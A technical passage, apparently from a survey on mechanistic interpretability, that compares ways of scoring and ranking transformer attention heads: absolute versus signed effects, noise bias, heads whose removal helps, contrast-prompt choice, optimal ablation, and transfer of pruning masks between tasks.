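One drawback of summing absolute effects over positions is that a connection with small effects at many positions can rank above one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by their largest absolute effect in a prompt instead of the sum, the top 1% of connections changed by 17.5%.

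Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the size of its signed mean effect, but deliberately estimate it by averaging absolute values. They use fast gradient estimates to decide which components to check by activation patching, and errors in those estimates could make a component's effects seem to cancel when they don't. The average of the absolute values is never smaller than the size of the signed mean, so with exact effects no component with a large signed mean could get a low score. Some components score highly even though their positive and negative effects largely cancel. Activation patching removes these components, which would otherwise stay in the ranking.

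Taking the absolute value of a head's effect on each token doesn't reveal cancellation within that effect. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit directly but also causes later layers to subtract 1, its total effect on that prompt is zero before any averaging. Kramár and colleagues found two MLP components whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

### Four rankings of the same heads

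The next table compares three invented heads under four rules.

| Head | Effects | Signed mean | Size of signed mean | Mean absolute effect | Help only (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | +0.5 on half of inputs, −0.5 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Helpful | +0.2 on every input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | −0.3 on every input | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Each rule ranks the heads differently. The signed mean ranks the helpful head first and the harmful head last, but it doesn't distinguish the mixed head from one that does nothing. The size of the signed mean doesn't distinguish them either, and it ranks the harmful head above the helpful one.

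The gradient score from Michel and colleagues, the average of |∂Loss/∂ξ_h|, estimates P + N, so it gives high scores to mixed and harmful heads as well as helpful ones. They found the absolute value crucial because, without it, strongly positive and strongly negative slopes from different inputs would cancel.

LAHIS, a score that Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, designed to find heads that matter for a particular language, counts only inputs where the head helps. With m as the head's multiplier, the score is

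LAHIS(h) = mean of |m · ∂Loss/∂m| · 1[∂Loss/∂m < 0]

The last factor is 1 if the slope is negative (turning the head down would raise the loss) and 0 otherwise. The derivation starts from the signed change in loss, P − N. Taking the absolute value of the gradient estimate turns this into P + N, and the last factor then removes N, leaving P. LAHIS therefore ranks the mixed head first and gives the harmful head the same score as an inactive one.

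The paper also describes the score as the absolute average weighted by the share of inputs with a negative slope, which is a different quantity from P. If a head helps by 0.1 on 90% of inputs and hurts by 1 on the other 10%, P is 0.09. Multiplying P + N by the share of inputs the head helps gives 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.17, which is nearly twice P, and more than half of it comes from the inputs the head hurts.

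Another reason to drop the signs applies to gradient scores. Multiplying a head's output by ξ_h is the same as multiplying its output weights by ξ_h. Training adjusts those weights until small changes no longer reduce the average loss, so after training the average slope of the loss with respect to ξ_h should be close to zero for every head. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) make the same point about image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. A signed gradient score would then be close to zero even for a head whose complete removal would severely hurt performance.

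If the average slope is zero, the estimated help and harm are equal. LAHIS is then half of Michel and colleagues' score (before they rescale it by layer), and the two scores rank the heads identically. The rankings can differ on text unlike the training mix, such as the single-language corpora on which Liu and colleagues use LAHIS.

Pruning the heads with the most negative signed means first may not give the best results. Molchanov and colleagues separately removed each of the 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of individual filters) in an image network and recorded the change in loss over the dataset. They then pruned in order of either the signed change or its absolute value. Pruning by absolute value gave higher accuracy, even though the signed order began with removals that each lowered the loss. They attribute this to instability that builds up as large changes accumulate. Michel and colleagues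 also got better results from their gradient score than from the score changes in single-head removals, but that comparison also changes the metric and the intervention.

Measures of circuit quality also differ in how they treat negative components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two measures. One rewards high task performance, which favours components with positive effects. The other rewards matching the full model, even where its behaviour is undesirable. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second measure ranks components by absolute score. A method that correctly identifies strong negative components therefore adds them to the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's performance and worsens the method's score.

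### Noise in absolute averages

Averaging absolute values counts random error as importance. If a head has no effect and the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute value of its measured effect is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

Head Y in the previous section had a true effect of 0.02 nats on every input. With a measurement error of 0.1 nats, its mean absolute effect is 0.081, while a useless head measured with the same error scores 0.080. More inputs make both figures more precise but don't widen the gap between them. In the signed mean, the errors largely cancel. With 5,000 inputs, its standard error is 0.0014, so Y's score of 0.02 is clearly above zero.

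The bias affects the order of heads most when some measurements are noisier than others. Under an absolute average, a useless head with an error of 0.1 ranks above a head that reliably helps by 0.05 with no error. Counting harmful effects as zero halves the bias to 0.4σ. The absolute value of the signed mean has a bias of 0.8σ/√n, which, unlike the other two, shrinks as the number of inputs n grows.

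Batching can change the bias without anyone noticing. If a program averages the slopes over a batch of 64 inputs before taking the absolute value, instead of taking it for each input, random errors partly cancel and a useless head's score falls to an eighth. Two programs with nominally the same formula could therefore rank the heads differently.

When the error comes from resample ablation, one remedy is to measure the effect on each input twice, with different replacements, and multiply the second measurement by the sign of the first. A useless head then averages zero, and the mixed head in the table still scores close to 0.5 if the error is small. However, this also underestimates effects that are small compared with the error, because the first measurement often has the wrong sign.

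Variation in the text also inflates absolute averages. In the earlier example where "Mary" follows 60% of the time, removing head A raises the loss by 0.523 if the next word is "Mary" and lowers it by 0.477 otherwise. P is then 0.314 and N is 0.191, so A looks like a mixed head even though it reduces the expected loss. Its mean absolute effect is 0.505, about four times its signed mean of 0.123. An absolute average of changes in loss therefore partly measures how strongly a head changes the output, whether or not the change is an improvement. Molchanov and colleagues consider this kind of variation useful for pruning, since the output depends on a component whose slope varies widely between inputs.

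### Heads whose removal improves the score

Michel and colleagues tested 96 head removals, and eight significantly changed the model's translation score at a threshold of p < 0.01. The score is BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones and runs from 0 to 100. Four of the eight removals improved the score, by 0.15 to 0.24 points from a baseline of 36.05, and the largest drop was 0.53 points. Even if no head mattered, about one of the 96 tests would be expected to give a significant result by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all eight changes, but it could easily explain one of them.

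Of the 96 removals, 71 raised the score, 22 lowered it and 3 left it the same to two decimal places, counting changes that were not significant. These counts don't show that most heads are harmful, because all 96 differences use the same baseline score and the median change is only +0.04. If the intact model happened to score 0.04 too low on this test set, a typical useless head would appear slightly harmful.

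Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for harmful heads more systematically. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, to judge in English whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in 15 languages. They scored heads with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members:

φ_h = mean of [accuracy with head h − accuracy without it]

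The average covers many random sets of the other heads. Held and Yang stopped removing heads once fewer than half remained, to save time and keep the scores relevant to a mostly complete model. They then pruned only the heads whose values were negative with high confidence, between four and nine per language.

Accuracy on separate test data rose in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.59 points. Removing the same number of heads, but choosing those with the lowest scores under Michel and colleagues' rule, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points on average. Removing random heads usually lowered it. Held and Yang had predicted this difference. The loss is sensitive to harmful heads as well as useful ones, so pruning by absolute gradient scores keeps both and removes heads that have little effect. However, the signed scores required about 100 times as much computation as the gradient scores.

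Held and Yang's largest gain was in labelling Chinese words by part of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%. About 5 of the 12 points may therefore come from disrupting a model that was doing badly on Chinese, rather than from removing those particular heads.

More recent language models show the same pattern. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, zeroed up to three heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They tested every head alone, kept the ten best candidates and tried every set of one, two or three of them. Zeroing the best set for each task raised accuracy on separate questions in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

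The separate test questions matter because, when many useless heads are tested, removing one of them can appear to raise accuracy by luck. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* reports that removing one head raised accuracy by 16% on counting and probability questions, but it selected the head and measured the gain on the same questions. If removing each of 48 useless heads changed 20% of the answers to 71 questions, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the best of the 48 removals would typically appear to raise accuracy by about 12 points.

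Whether a head counts as harmful also depends on which output the researcher wants. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions such as "do not mention the Eiffel" and measured how likely they were to produce the forbidden word. They disabled every head in Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and classed 26.7% of heads as making the forbidden word more likely, 29.7% as making it less likely and 43.7% as neutral. Individual heads changed the forbidden word's score by up to 4 logits in either direction, enough to multiply or divide its odds by about 55.

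Most of the heads they count as active must have very small effects, since they also report that 15 to 20 heads typically account for at least 80% of the total. The heads that promote the forbidden word are harmful only because of the instruction. A head that raises the logit of "Eiffel" after a mention of Paris would help if the prompt asked for a famous landmark there.

### When a gain doesn't mean that the head is harmful

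The gain from removing a head may hold only on the data used to measure it. In Held and Yang's sentence task, the fifth head of layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. The head seems to matter little in Swahili, since removing it along with all the other heads that had negative values for English lowered Swahili accuracy by only 0.1 points. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is a clearer case because it hurts performance on IOI but improves it on web text.

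Nguyen and colleagues show how successful training can produce such a head. In their simplified model, two equally common tasks share an input U, which is either 1 or −1. The model should ignore U on task A and multiply it by some number, say 2, on task B. It uses the same multiplier for both tasks, so the best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this multiplier in one head. Removing that head changes the multiplier to 0, so the error falls to 0 on task A but rises to 4 on task B.

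The head has an effect of −1 on task A, where it hurts performance, and +3 on task B, so its signed mean over both tasks is +1. Removing it would improve performance on task A, including on new data, but would be a mistake for anyone who cares about both tasks equally. Nguyen and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in their three language models.

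Removing a head can also lower the loss by improving calibration. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives its choice a probability of 95% and is right 80% of the time. If removing a head lowers that probability to 80% without changing any choices, the average loss falls from 0.64 to 0.50 nats. The head is harmful as measured by loss, but removing it doesn't change accuracy. Dividing every logit of the intact model by about 2.1 would give the same improvement. Comparing the ablated model with the rescaled intact model would therefore show whether the head does any harm beyond making the model overconfident.

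Accuracy can improve for a similar reason. If a model answers "no" too often on yes-or-no questions, removing any head that makes "no" more likely may raise accuracy, even if that head carries useful evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points on a yes-or-no reading test could partly come from such a shift towards "yes". An easy first test would be to check whether the share of "yes" answers changed.

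A head may also be harmful only while certain other heads are present. Suppose two heads each lower the logit of a repeated word by 1, the best total reduction is 1.4, and the error is the square of the distance from that total. The error is 0.36 with both heads, 0.16 with one, and 1.96 with neither. Each head looks harmful because removing it alone lowers the error, but removing both makes the error more than five times as large.

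Causal head gating (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) scores all heads together. It gives every head a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and adjusts the gates to reduce the loss on a task, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then continues the adjustment in two versions, one with a slight push towards 1 and the other with a slight push towards 0. The method classes a head as facilitating if its gate stays high in both versions, interfering if it stays low in both, and irrelevant if it follows the push. Because the gates respond to the average loss, a head that helps on some examples and harms equally on others can look irrelevant.

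Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models, repeating it ten times for each task with different random seeds. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
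| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Many heads interfere in at least one run, but almost none interfere in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which others are active, and that a model contains several different sets of heads that can each do the task. The figures for "at least one run" may overstate how common this dependence is, because a head with an 8% chance of counting as interfering in any one run would have a 57% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. The fact that almost no head interferes in every run is stronger evidence that harm is not a fixed property of a head.

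The sign of a head's score doesn't always show whether removing the head helps or hurts performance. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a negative score means that a head's support for the right answer comes mainly from outside the passage containing the relevant information. Removing the 50 heads with the most negative scores affected neither retrieval from the text nor answers from stored knowledge.

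*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scored heads with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Zeroing a few heads with extreme scores raised accuracy, whether the scores were positive or negative. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers went on to zero heads with less extreme scores of either sign. On one task, this happened in a 3-billion-parameter model after they had zeroed 100 heads with negative scores or 200 with positive scores. Accuracy declined more gradually when they zeroed random heads. Many heads with negative scores were therefore necessary for accuracy, at least once the others had been zeroed.

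## Constructed prompts, contrast prompts and natural text

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small hurts performance on IOI prompts but helps on web text, so its score depends on the text a researcher chooses. For most scores, the researcher replaces the head's output, usually with a value computed from reference data, and measures how the model's output changes on test data. In activation patching, the reference data is a single contrast prompt, the other member of the clean and corrupted pair, while in mean ablation it is a whole dataset.

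### What a template buys and costs

A researcher who builds a sentence from a template knows the right answer in advance. The IOI template also supplies an obvious wrong answer, the repeated name, which makes the logit difference easy to define. Two prompts from the same template can have the same length, grammar and topic and differ in only one word, so comparing them excludes any head that does the same thing in both. A sentence from a web page, by contrast, may have several reasonable continuations, and it has no obvious wrong answer and no matching version that differs in a single word.

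However, a template shows a head in only one of its uses, and the researcher chooses how common that behaviour is. Suppose a model has to choose between two names once in every 10,000 predictions on web text, and a head adds 1 logit to the right name each time. The head's average score is 1 on templated prompts and 0.0001 on web text. Collecting 500 such cases from web text would mean searching about 5 million tokens, which is a good reason to use a template, but the templated score doesn't measure how often the head is useful.

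### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for viewing what a head attends to across a large sample of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) used it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, including some that earlier research had used narrow tasks to describe.

One of these is an early-layer head that attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with heads in the layer before, measures the line's width. On a broad sample of text, the same head also attends from "776" back to "1" when the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into those two pieces, and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined. They also formed separate clusters in a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the head's activations vary most.

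However, when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, this head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that wasn't apparent from the natural examples.

Earlier work had also identified a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. The natural examples that activated it most included a conversation between two speakers and other passages where the model was about to repeat something from the context, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case that Luger and colleagues analysed, the head attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The activations formed one continuous cloud, without clusters. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general job, of which answering multiple-choice questions is a small part, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test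 on the rest.

A third head attends mostly between places, people and teams, in a pattern that is hard to identify from natural examples. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the item that doesn't belong. They generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on which country a city is in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

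The head's weights support this result. Attention depends on how well a vector computed at the current token (the query) matches one computed at an earlier token (the key). After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, before the head's weights are applied, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head changes the similarity from positive to negative.

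Even with this explanation, Luger and colleagues could not make sense of many natural examples. Some don't involve places, and some show attention between places in the same region. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia taken from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention was 0.27. The odd-one-out rule therefore seems to apply here too, but no one could see it from the words alone. The researchers consider the rule only part of what the head does.

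### Attention patterns are not importance scores

Luger and colleagues show where these heads attend, what makes them attend there and what they write into the residual stream, but they did not ablate any of them. The swap from Ivory Coast to Zambia shows a causal effect on the head's attention, but the model's predictions could be the same with or without the head.

A large attention weight does not show that a head is important. The vector it multiplies may be small, later layers may not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information. The novelty heads in Llama 3.1 70B, for example, attend to the odd symbol in a pattern but hardly affect the answer. To find out whether the odd-one-out head matters, a researcher could ablate it on the 185 sentences and on natural text about places, and measure the change in loss on each.

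### The contrast prompt defines what counts

Activation patching can't detect a head whose output is the same on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. For example, each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if a corrupted prompt differs only in the second "John", every head's output before that word is the same in both runs. Previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 contribute to IOI just after the first "John", so patching with this pair of prompts can't detect that contribution. *APP* (2025) also points out that previous token heads keep the same attention pattern on clean and corrupted prompts but can still be critical to a task.

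Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of corrupted words can change a list of important heads. The table lists the heads they detected with the logit difference, grouped by role in the IOI circuit.

| Type of head | Second "John" changed to "Mary" | First "John" and "Mary" changed to random names |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None |
| Name mover | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
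| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Changing the second "John" keeps the first two names the same but changes which one is repeated. Restoring an S-inhibition head brings back the signal to avoid "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and the metric improves. When random names replace the first two, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt. An S-inhibition head can still steer the name movers to a position, but that position holds the wrong name. Only a head whose stored output already contains "Mary" can restore it. Zhang and Nanda similarly explain that each corruption traces different information through the model, and they advise researchers to try several.

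This doesn't fully explain why heads 9.6 and 10.0 aren't detected when the second "John" is changed. These heads should also write a different name in each run, so their effects are unlikely to be exactly zero. The S-inhibition heads' large effects may have raised the detection cutoff above the effects of 9.6 and 10.0.

A similar problem arises in the greater-than task. The usual contrast for "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" changes the start year to 1501, so that almost any ending is valid. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, tested this contrast without patching. They traced each prediction backwards through GPT-2 small, kept the connections that contributed more than a set share at each step, and counted a head as active if any of its connections remained. All the heads that were important for the original prompts were also important when the start year ended in "01".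 When it ended in "00", the heads associated with the greater-than task became less important.

Ferrando and Voita argue that "01" is a poor contrast because the model still has to rule out "00" as an ending. But if the end year has to be later than the start year, "00" is also an invalid ending when the start year ends in "00". The two contrasts therefore require almost the same arithmetic, and the difference may come more from how the model processes round years.

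Their "01" result is compatible with the original patching study, although they say it contradicts that study. A head can be active on both prompts and still produce different outputs, for example by promoting endings above 17 on one and above 01 on the other. Patching detects that difference, but subtracting one activity rate from the other does not. Zhang and Nanda used "01" as their contrast and still detected several of the greater-than heads.

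On IOI, Ferrando and Voita found several heads that were active on nearly every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. Subtracting the activity on prompts with three different names removed these heads from the results. The previous token heads were important for both kinds of prompt. Whether such heads are "important for IOI" depends on whether the term covers everything the model needs to complete the sentence or only what it needs specifically when a name repeats.

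Natural text can also be a badly matched contrast. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts to search Gemma 2 2B for features (directions in the model's activations) linked to sycophancy. It kept those prompts fixed and changed only the contrast set. When the contrast set was encyclopedia articles or web pages, the features it found had no effect on sycophancy, because the comparison also picked up everything related to the multiple-choice format. Although this result is for features, subtracting a badly matched contrast would cause the same problem for heads.

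Even a well-matched pair may differ in more than the researcher intended. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied clock-time problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.9 nats, compared with at most 0.5 on the other kinds of prompt. Moving the leading head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation produced a rise of 1.34. The head was carrying something broader about the prompt, which a researcher without the control could easily have mistaken for the instruction to add.

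### Noise instead of another word

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that encode the key words, so they don't have to choose a contrasting word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, using noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the token vectors.

When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", head 0.10 appeared harmful under both probability and KL. Its effect was also negative under logit difference, though smaller. This negative effect is almost certainly misleading, because head 0.10 is a duplicate token head, which helps the model by signalling that the name is repeated. The negative effect never appeared when they replaced the token instead of adding noise. They found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, and they suggest that noise disrupts early layers most because heads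 there receive the altered vectors directly.

Noise also disrupted heads much later in the model. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After token replacement, they did the same with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers recovered all of the lost logit difference after token replacement, but only 49% after noise.

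The disagreement was worse on the greater-than task. With the logit difference as the metric, noise made three heads (6.1, 8.6 and 9.5) appear harmful, while token replacement made none appear harmful. When Zhang and Nanda scored the same noisy runs with probability or KL, they detected head 6.1 as helpful.

They recommend token replacement where possible because it keeps the input similar to the model's training data. On IOI, noise gave negative heads more room to lower the correct name's probability, but a milder contrast prompt might do the same without the disruption that noise causes.

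### Averages depend on the reference data too

Mean ablation needs no contrast prompt, but the average can act as one, because it keeps whatever all the reference prompts share.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every name on all IOI prompts, and another 0.5 to the right name. Over many IOI prompts with varied names, the head's average output adds about 2 to every name, while the extra 0.5 is spread over so many names that it adds almost nothing to any one of them. Replacing the head's output with this average therefore removes only the preference for the right name. If the average instead comes from web text, where the head promotes names on 5% of tokens, it adds only 0.1 to each name, so the ablation also removes 1.9 of the general boost.

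Both ablations reduce the logit difference by 0.5, because the boost to all names cancels. The probability of the right name falls much further with the web-text average. The choice of reference data can therefore matter a lot for one metric and not at all for another. To study how the model picks between names, it is better to use the IOI average, or the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used to remove the repetition as well. The web-text average comes closer to measuring what the model loses without the head, although it may disrupt later layers that normally receive a different input in an IOI sentence.

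*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes a way to reduce that confusion. It distinguishes two kinds of damage from an ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the head provided about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or create a combination of signals that it never met in training. The paper argues that importance should measure deletion, so the replacement should be the constant that does least harm:

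a* = the value of a that minimises the mean over x ~ D of KL(M(x), M_{h=a}(x))

Here M_{h=a} is the model with head h's output fixed at a. The method starts from the head's average output and improves it by gradient descent. Zero and the average output are also constants, so neither can give a smaller effect than the best constant, a*. The same holds for resample ablation with randomly chosen inputs, because its average effect can't be lower than that of the best single replacement.

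The next table compares the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small for IOI. The contrast prompts replaced the names with random, distinct ones.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt scores | Median ratio of the optimal-ablation effect to this method's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 18% |
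| Mean over contrast prompts | 0.833 | 32% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Contrast prompt | 1 | 89% |

For a typical component, choosing a better constant than the mean could avoid about two thirds of the effect of mean ablation. Optimal ablation scores correlate highly with contrast-prompt scores, which is encouraging mainly because optimal ablation doesn't need a contrast prompt, and contrast prompts can be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. But the correlation is only as informative as the contrast prompts, and a different contrast could give different scores.

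Optimal ablation also doesn't remove the dependence on the test data. It measures how well the model could do on D without this head's response to the particular input, and the best constant depends on D. The constant contains no information about which IOI prompt the model is given, but it can contain whatever helps on all of them. In the example above, the best constant over IOI prompts would still add about 2 to the logit of every name, so the head's general boost would look unimportant. If D were web text, the best constant would be different.

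### The same heads on constructed and natural text

The most direct way to test a result from constructed prompts is to measure the same head on natural text. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did this for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They began with lists of numbers, days, months and letters, passed each token through a head's weights, and checked whether the next item in the list got a higher logit than any other item. A successor head is one that passes this check for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

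They then ran Pythia 1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile and mean-ablated the head's direct effect on the logits, using the same passages as reference data. Of the total rise in loss, 38% came from predictions that continued a sequence, such as "15" after "14- and". The head also helped to complete acronyms, as in "Microsoft Test Manager (MTM)", which the list-based test could not have revealed. The 38% covers only predictions where removing the head raised the loss, so it leaves out any harm the head does.

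The shares depend on which effects the ablation includes. The next table separates the head's direct effect from its indirect effect through later layers, both measured by resample ablation.

| Effect | Next in sequence | Acronym | Later in sequence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | 6% | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | 30% | 7% | 11% | 6% |

Of the four named behaviours, continuing a sequence contributes the most to both the direct and total effects, so the list-based test identified a real and important use of the head. But more than half of the total benefit comes from something else, and much of that fits none of the four categories.

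The head often helps with sequences, but the model may not usually need it for them, so Gould and colleagues tested this separately. They collected 64 examples of numbered lists and similar sequences from natural text, and in all 64, head 12.0 supported the correct next token more than any other head did. They call the head necessary for this task, but the test measures only its direct effect, not whether the model would get the answer wrong without it.

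In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) describes two groups of heads that look very different on constructed prompts and similar on ordinary text. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on short stories mixed with a memory test, in which the model reads a sentence containing a secret code and has to repeat the code later. Xu then zeroed heads in the first layer and measured accuracy on the test and ordinary language-modelling loss. With no heads zeroed, accuracy was 84.3% and loss was 1.706 nats.

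| Heads zeroed | Change in accuracy (points) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | −69.2 | 0.117 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 | +0.4 | 0.096 |
| 15 | −24.7 | 0.019 |
| 14 | −7.1 | 0.009 |
| 6 | −3.6 | 0.034 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 0.006 |

The memory test depends on the first group and not the second, but removing either group raises the loss by about 0.1 nats. The ranking of individual heads also changes, with head 15 mattering most for the test and head 6 for the loss. The metric changes along with the data, so the text alone may not explain the whole difference. The loss differences between individual heads are also small.

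Constructed prompts can also understate a head's importance when the model rarely completes them correctly. The standard test for induction uses random tokens, in which a pair appears once and its first token then appears again. In Xu's study, three larger models, each with about a billion active parameters, gave the right continuation only 1% to 5% of the time. Ablating a head can't lower an accuracy of 1% by more than one percentage point, so even a crucial head will score low on that metric.

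Xu also uses web text, restricted to positions where the next token has already appeared in the passage. This keeps natural wording while making the behaviour common enough to measure. But the filter depends on the actual next token, so it excludes positions where copying any earlier token would be wrong. Head 10.7 would probably look harmful on such a sample, as it does on IOI.

Measures that don't involve ablation show similar changes. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) studied four heads that appeared to detect repeated words. On templated text, they attended to the earlier copy 51 to 146 times as much as they attended elsewhere. On 761 encyclopedia passages, the ratio was lower, at 15 to 54, partly because words like "the" repeat so often. The head with the lowest ratio attended broadly to all earlier text.

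In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much each head's output differs from a prediction based on its average behaviour for the tokens present. On web text, the induction heads scored in the bottom third. When each passage appeared twice in a row, the scores of heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 rose the most, by between 0.48 and 0.64. The score of head 2.7, which carries information about position, fell from 0.395 to 0.166.

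This score does not measure causal importance. All three duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit are among the 15 lowest-scoring heads, because their behaviour is easy to predict from the tokens alone. Still, the result shows why a stable ranking can be misleading. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads by a related score on two separate halves of the web text, the rank correlation was 0.999. More text of the same kind would hardly have changed that ranking, and it would still have contained too little repetition to show what the induction heads can do.

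## Whether head rankings and pruning masks transfer between tasks

A head ranking that is stable on one kind of text may still be a poor guide to which heads matter for a different task. People who prune models often have to assume that rankings transfer, because they choose which heads to remove using one dataset and then use the model for something else. Testing this assumption involves three separate questions: whether the heads rank in a similar order on both tasks, whether the most important heads are the same, and whether a pruning mask chosen on one task preserves performance on the other.

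### Why similar rankings don't guarantee that a mask transfers

A pruning mask can fail to transfer between two tasks even when their head rankings are highly correlated. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and tasks A and B rank them in the same order, except that the last head for A is first for B. Every other head moves down one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 99² + 99 = 9,900 and the Spearman rank correlation is 0.94. The two tasks also share nine of their top ten heads. But a mask that removes the ten lowest-ranked heads for task A removes the most important head for task B.

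Two tasks can also give the same pruning mask even when their head rankings differ substantially. Suppose the top 50 heads on task A appear in reverse order on task B, and so do the bottom 50. The rank correlation is then only 0.50 and the two top tens have no heads in common, but removing the bottom 50 heads gives the same mask on either task.

Rank correlation between two tasks' head scores does not measure which heads fall below the pruning cutoff, which is all that determines the mask, or how much removing those heads lowers performance on the second task. A mask also removes many heads at once, so a mask from task A can remove two heads that scored low on task B only because each could replace the other.

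### Early comparisons in BERT and translation models

In 2019, Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second dataset for each task, drawn from a different domain. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, for BERT, and translating English to French, for a translation model. The correlation between heads' effects on the two datasets was above 0.5 for both tasks, and the heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have large effects on the other.

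They called these heads "universally" important, although they compared datasets only within the original task. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset explain only a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. The true agreement is probably higher, because most of the single-head effects on translation were too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and scored each head by how much its strongest connection between two tokens contributed to the right answer. The scores were strongly correlated across the three datasets that involve comparing the meanings of two sentences. The important heads for the fourth task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, differed from those for two of the other three.

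This result has two possible explanations besides the similarity of the tasks. The three similar tasks all take a pair of sentences as input, while the sentiment task takes a single sentence. Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT separately on each dataset, so changes from fine-tuning may have affected the result.

In *Pruning Redundant Mappings in Transformer Models via Spectral-Normalized Identity Prior*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020) pruned BERT while fine-tuning it on three tasks. They found that the important heads were distributed across layers in similar ways, but the exact heads removed differed between tasks, and they concluded that pruning should be task-specific. However, if several heads in a layer can do the same job, chance may decide which of them is kept, so two runs on the same task could also end with different heads.

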